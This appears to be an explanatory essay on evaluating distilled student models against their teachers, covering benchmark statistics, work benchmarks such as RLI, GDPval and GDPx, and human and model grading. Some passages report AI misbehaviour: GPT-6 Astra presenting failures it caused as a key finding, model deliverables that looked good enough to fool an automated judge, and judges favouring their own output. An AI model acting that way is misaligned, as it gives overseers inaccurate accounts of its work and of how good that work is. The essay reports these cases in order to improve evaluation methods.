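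Training can raise a student's single-try score but lower its pass@1024 if it helps with easy questions and hurts with hard ones. Suppose the student's chance of success per try rises from 50% to 70% on an easy question and falls from 1% to 0.1% on a hard one. Its average single-try score rises from 25.5% to about 35%, but its average pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 82%.

A model given enough tries can also solve problems by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a base model that reached 100% on a probability task with 8,192 tries, but the task had only 30 possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. To guard against this, researchers should read the successful solutions or use questions whose answers are harder to guess. Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, and *Revisiting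 Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends treating it as informative but not exhaustive.

A fair comparison gives the teacher and the student the same number of tries. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested a distilled 8-billion-parameter student on 44 unfamiliar tasks. The teacher succeeded on 20 in one try. The student had two tries, succeeding on 9 tasks in one and 11 in the other, for a total of 14 different tasks. The paper counts this as 0.70 of the teacher's capability, but the teacher might have succeeded on more than 20 with a second try. There is also no score on these tasks for the student before distillation, so we can't tell how much distillation helped.

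Brief retraining can also reveal an ability that a student has but doesn't use, as in the experiments where training a student on a few of its own chat replies restored most of its performance in mathematics. Because retraining can also teach a new skill, researchers should train a model that never had the ability on the same examples. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill, but if only the student improves, it probably had the skill already. A failure to recover is weaker evidence, since other examples might have worked.

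### Comparing models question by question

Comparing a student with its teacher question by question makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a teacher solves 160 of 200 questions and its student solves 146. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. But suppose both models solve 142 of the questions. The teacher alone then solves 18 and the student alone solves 4. If the two were equally good, those 22 questions should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time.

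*Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a related method. It pairs a model's results on each item before and after distillation, randomly swaps the "before" and "after" labels 50,000 times, and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the real one. It applies this test to both the reasoning task used for distillation and a different one.

The questions a student fails may have something in common. In the experiment with invented arithmetic, a student that lacked the facts set out every step properly but wrote wrong values, such as 0135 instead of 8135. A student that knew the facts but couldn't handle branches looked up every value correctly and combined them in the wrong order. In the invoice week, a misremembered discount and a failure to check the policy's date could produce the same wrong total, but the two mistakes need different training. Li and colleagues' prefix recovery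 test can show roughly where the student gets stuck in a long solution.

Researchers should check any pattern on new questions, because patterns can arise by chance. Kim and colleagues looked at 18 MATH-500 questions that their base model had solved between one and four times in 256 tries. The student they had trained on familiar problems never solved seven of these in 256 tries. They interpret this as the student losing hard questions in exchange for easier ones. But a model that solves a question once in 256 tries on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256. The base model might also have failed to solve several of the 18 if they had run it again.

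### Public and private tests

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from tuning directly to them, but it also makes many of these checks harder, because outsiders can't look for mistakes in the questions or sort a student's failures by type. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. The owner of a private test may also have a conflict of interest, for example if it sells consulting to the companies whose models it ranks.

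Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private but publishing the design, including what the test measures and the evidence that it is valid. They point to the SAT, a US university admissions test. Its owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Keeping test questions secret is harder in AI because testers must send each question to a closed model's developer, who could store it. A tester can run an open-weight student privately, but usually not its closed teacher. Comparing the two exposes the questions to the teacher's developer, which may give the teacher an advantage in the next comparison.

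A test's owner could instead write one large pool of questions and publish a randomly chosen half, which would still let outsiders inspect a fair sample of the test. The halves would be similar in content and difficulty, so if a student later did much better on the public half, its developers probably trained it on those questions or tuned it towards them.

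## Comparing student and teacher on realistic work

Researchers can use altered benchmark questions to check whether a student has really learned a type of problem. To measure how far it trails its teacher on office work, they have to give both models actual work and judge the results. Benchmark designers mostly avoid this because they want tests that run quickly and can be graded automatically. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) proposes giving up some rigor to test models on tasks people really do at work, and repeating the test regularly.

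The same tasks should go to the teacher, the student and a copy of the student from before distillation.

### Choosing the tasks

A company that wants to know how a student would do in its finance office can draw tasks at random from a log of what staff asked for over the past few months. Someone choosing tasks by hand will tend to pick ones that are easy to describe and grade, and those are probably the most like the student's training data. The tasks should also come from many clients, because 200 tasks that all involve the same five suppliers share the same quirks and provide less evidence than 200 unrelated ones.

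Large work benchmarks can't draw their tasks from one company's log, and each leaves something out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, the RLI, built from samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each of the 240 projects has a client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered, and the median project took 11.5 hours. The researchers dropped projects that required talking to people or waiting for a result, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. They also made sure that the brief and files contained everything needed for the job. This makes the test fair, but a student that never notices missing information would lose few points for it.

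GDPval's expert-written tasks take a person four to seven hours on average, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth the most money, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A student's recovery ratio on one collection may not hold on the other.

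Choosing tasks by difficulty can bias the comparison. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its work test once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it. This makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but if a developer drops the tasks that the teacher passes, the student looks closer to the teacher than it is. Researchers should therefore finalize the sample of tasks before any of the three models attempts it.

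### Tools, time and money

All the models need the same files, instructions and number of attempts. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In Epoch AI's February trial, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 received two rounds of comments on a draft article, about forty comments in total. Feedback is realistic, but graders have to limit it, or the weaker model will get more help because it makes more mistakes.

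It is less clear whether the student and teacher should use the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which gives newer RLI results, describes running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, with added tools for operating a desktop. This shows each model near its best. However, a distilled student may have no scaffold of its own, and fine-tuned models can do much worse in an unfamiliar one. Running both models in the teacher's scaffold and then in the one the student trained with would show how much of the gap depends on the scaffold.

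RLI allows up to 24 hours and $50 per project, but $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. With a $50 limit, Fable 5 would have exhausted its budget on many projects. A company choosing between a cheap student and an expensive teacher might still prefer equal budgets, since it could run the student several times for the price of one teacher run. To compare abilities, it makes more sense to set one token limit that few runs reach and report costs separately.

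If the token limit is too low, unfinished runs look like a lack of ability, and a student that learned to write very long traces may suffer more than its teacher. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made this mistake when Epoch AI asked it to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

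Safety filters can bias the comparison toward the student. Kan and colleagues note that filters lowered the overall GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they also publish a ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. If a closed teacher's filters block a request and its open student has no filters, the student can win that task without being more capable. Researchers should count blocked requests separately from failures.

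### Grading by people

Graders should not know which model did the work. In GDPval, experts compared deliverables without knowing which came from a person and which from an AI. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because file names, leftover agent markup and phrases the model often uses can still identify it. Someone outside the grading team can rename the files and remove the markup, but changing the phrasing would alter the work being graded.

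Graders also need a standard. A rubric awards credit for separate items, such as "uses the discount policy in force in March". It shows why work received its score, but work can meet most of the items and still be useless. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics and found that some deliverables satisfied the items but fell short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Maintainers applied a similar standard when they rejected patches that had passed every test.

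Acceptance has the opposite weakness, because a report with one wrong figure counts the same as a blank page. Researchers could record both measures and how long an expert would need to make the work usable. In Epoch AI's February trial, Claude's article still had so many small errors after two rounds of comments that the author would rather have started again.

GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, according to the podcast Justified Posteriors, whereas RLI reports agreement above 94%. The two figures aren't comparable. The agents in RLI's first round failed almost every project, and if two graders each accepted a random 3% of deliverables, they would agree on

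0.97² + 0.03² = 94%

of them by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For a choice between two equally likely verdicts, 70% agreement gives a κ of 0.4. For RLI, κ depends on how much acceptable work was in the sample that the graders shared. High agreement on work that is nearly all bad doesn't tell us whether graders would agree about a borderline case, and a good student will produce many of those.

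### Grading by models

Expert time is expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for RLI that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center tuned the judge's threshold on four older models so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' 3.3%, then tested it on two newer models.

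| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But newer models' work fooled it more often. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this. On GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

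A lenient judge does not necessarily distort the recovery ratio. Suppose it accepts a share h of good work and a share f of bad work. A model whose true success rate is p then gets a measured score of

f + (h − f)p.

R stays the same if h and f are the same for all three models, because f cancels in every difference and (h − f) cancels in the ratio. R changes when the judge is more lenient towards some models than others. For GPT-5.5, the RLI judge must have accepted at least 12% of the work that people rejected, compared with at most about 3% for the older models. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT showed that a teacher's style is easier to copy than the quality of its work, so a distilled student could also benefit from a lenient judge.

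The risk is greater if the judge is the teacher or a closely related model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models in Epoch AI's November test preferred their own output to better human work. Such a judge might also favour a student that has learned to write like it, but not the same student before distillation. Suppose the true scores are 20 for the untrained student, 32 for the distilled student and 50 for the teacher, so R is 0.40. If the judge's preference for its own style adds 8 points to the scores of the distilled student and the teacher, R rises to 20/38, or 0.53. The reported finding concerns models judging their own work, so it is a reason to expect a bias towards their students but doesn't measure its size.

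A judge from an unrelated model family is safer, and showing the two answers in random order guards against a preference for whichever comes first. People should also grade a random sample of each model's work. Researchers can then estimate h and f separately for the untrained student, the distilled student and the teacher, rather than relying on one overall agreement figure that would hide a difference between them.

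### A worked example

The scores here are invented. A developer tests the three models on a mathematics benchmark and on 200 tasks drawn at random from a company's log. For the 200 tasks, experts mark each response as acceptable or not without knowing which model wrote it.

| Tasks | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 40% | 78% | 80% | 38/40 = 0.95 |
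| Realistic | 20% | 32% | 50% | 12/30 = 0.40 |

The student is 2 points behind its teacher on the benchmark and 18 points behind on the realistic tasks. The developer compares the two models task by task to see how much of the 18-point gap could be due to chance.

| | Teacher succeeds | Teacher fails |
|---|---|---|
| Student succeeds | 50 | 14 |
| Student fails | 50 | 86 |

Only the 64 tasks on which the models had different results affect the gap. If b is the number that only the teacher solved, c the number that only the student solved, and n the total, then

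gap = (b − c)/n = (50 − 14)/200 = 0.18

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(64 − 6.48) / 200 ≈ 0.038.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.4 points, either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 11 to 25 points. The student is almost certainly behind on this kind of work, but the size of the gap is still fairly uncertain. If we knew the teacher's 30-point lead over the untrained student exactly, the same interval would put R between about 0.15 and 0.65.

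With 40 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error would be √5 times as large, and the interval would run from about 1 to 35 points. R could be between −0.15 and 0.95. The developer could not rule out that the student had recovered as much of the gap as on the benchmark, or that distillation had made it slightly worse at realistic work. Even that interval is too narrow, because the approximation is poor for so few tasks. Rounded to whole tasks, the teacher would solve 10 that the student failed, and the student would solve 3 that the teacher failed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

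The teacher's lead over the untrained student is also an estimate, so the developer can draw 200 tasks from the original 200 with replacement, keep the three models' results for each task together, recompute R, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed values give an interval for R. If many tasks come from the same client, the developer should instead draw clients with replacement and include all of each client's tasks.

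Testing three models on 200 tasks means grading 600 pieces of work. At half an hour each, that takes 300 hours of expert time, which helps explain why realistic comparisons are often small. Comparing rates of rare, catastrophic errors requires an even larger sample. In GDPval's first results, 2.7% of the AI's work was catastrophically wrong, according to Justified Posteriors. At that rate, a teacher would make about five such errors in 200 tasks, and a student with twice the error rate would make about eleven. That difference could easily be due to chance.

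### What current work benchmarks show

When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the standard of the paid professional. In the Center for AI Safety's newer results, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. On 240 projects, these rates correspond to 15, 20 and 38 successes. Some of the increase since 2025 may come from the test setup, in which a second agent now critiques the first agent's work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

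The results also cast some doubt on the idea that students should fall further behind on longer tasks. On RLI, the models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly on jobs that had taken professionals longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some jobs that take a person hours. The time a professional needs is evidently a poor guide to how many chances a model has to go wrong. A test of whether mistakes compound should vary the number of dependent steps within one kind of work.

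AI comes much closer to matching professionals on GDPval than on RLI. In GDPval's first results, a Claude Opus model had a win rate of 47.6% against human experts, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had reached parity, according to Epoch AI. GDPval's tasks are shorter and include much less of the design, audio and video work that makes up a large part of RLI. A student could therefore be close to its teacher on GDPval and far behind it on RLI without either result being wrong.

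On GDPx, whose 206 tasks are meant to challenge the strongest models, the best score in early November 2026 was 12%. Nearly every model scored exactly 0 on the finance and legal tasks. If neither the student nor the teacher can do any of the tasks, both score 0 and the test can't show which is better. A comparison needs enough tasks that the teacher can do and the untrained student can't.

### Similar index scores, different work

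Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how much two models with similar benchmark results can differ. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise work of that quality from an employee. The items the models met may also have been the easier ones. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered graph, whereas a staff designer made a simple, readable one.

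The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis and worse on tasks that required judgement. Open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. This fits the longer lags that open models show outside public benchmarks.

In the November round, Hong gave GPT-6.2 Astra's work an average grade of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

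Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from different companies and are not teacher and student, so the 17 points are not evidence about distillation. They show only that models with equal scores on an index can perform unequally on realistic work. This is partly because an index is an average. For the models' earlier versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind in software engineering, 164 to 167.

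The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November round had 11 tasks, as October's did, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The order is different on GDPx, where *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its weak results in software engineering. So the choice of tasks can determine which model comes out ahead, even among tests of realistic work.

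### Safety research with and without a measure of success

AI safety research includes work that a program can score and work that takes expert judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

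In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

These results don't show that AI is getting worse where success can't be measured, even if it has caught up with researchers where success can be measured. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, so even the best model in August may have been little better than guessing. Its score is also more likely to include some luck because it was the best of several. A newer model that scores 50% could have the same ability.

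The August studies also differ in much more than whether a program can measure success. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents had to produce a method, and a measurable failure lets a researcher try one method, see the result and try another. The TASTE models had to judge someone else's plan before anyone had carried it out. The studies also used different models and different human comparisons, which were researchers' ideas in the first study and experts' verdicts in the second. Neither study tested a model against its own teacher.

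A closer comparison would test the same models on the same failures. Each model would first rank several proposed methods for reducing a failure such as sycophancy, then develop its own. Researchers would run all the proposals and use the measured results, rather than expert opinion, as the answer key. This would separate the ability to judge methods from the ability to produce them, but only for failures researchers already know how to measure. For the rest of safety research, the answer key is still expert opinion, and if people match it only 77% of the time, a model could disagree with the experts on some pairs and be right.
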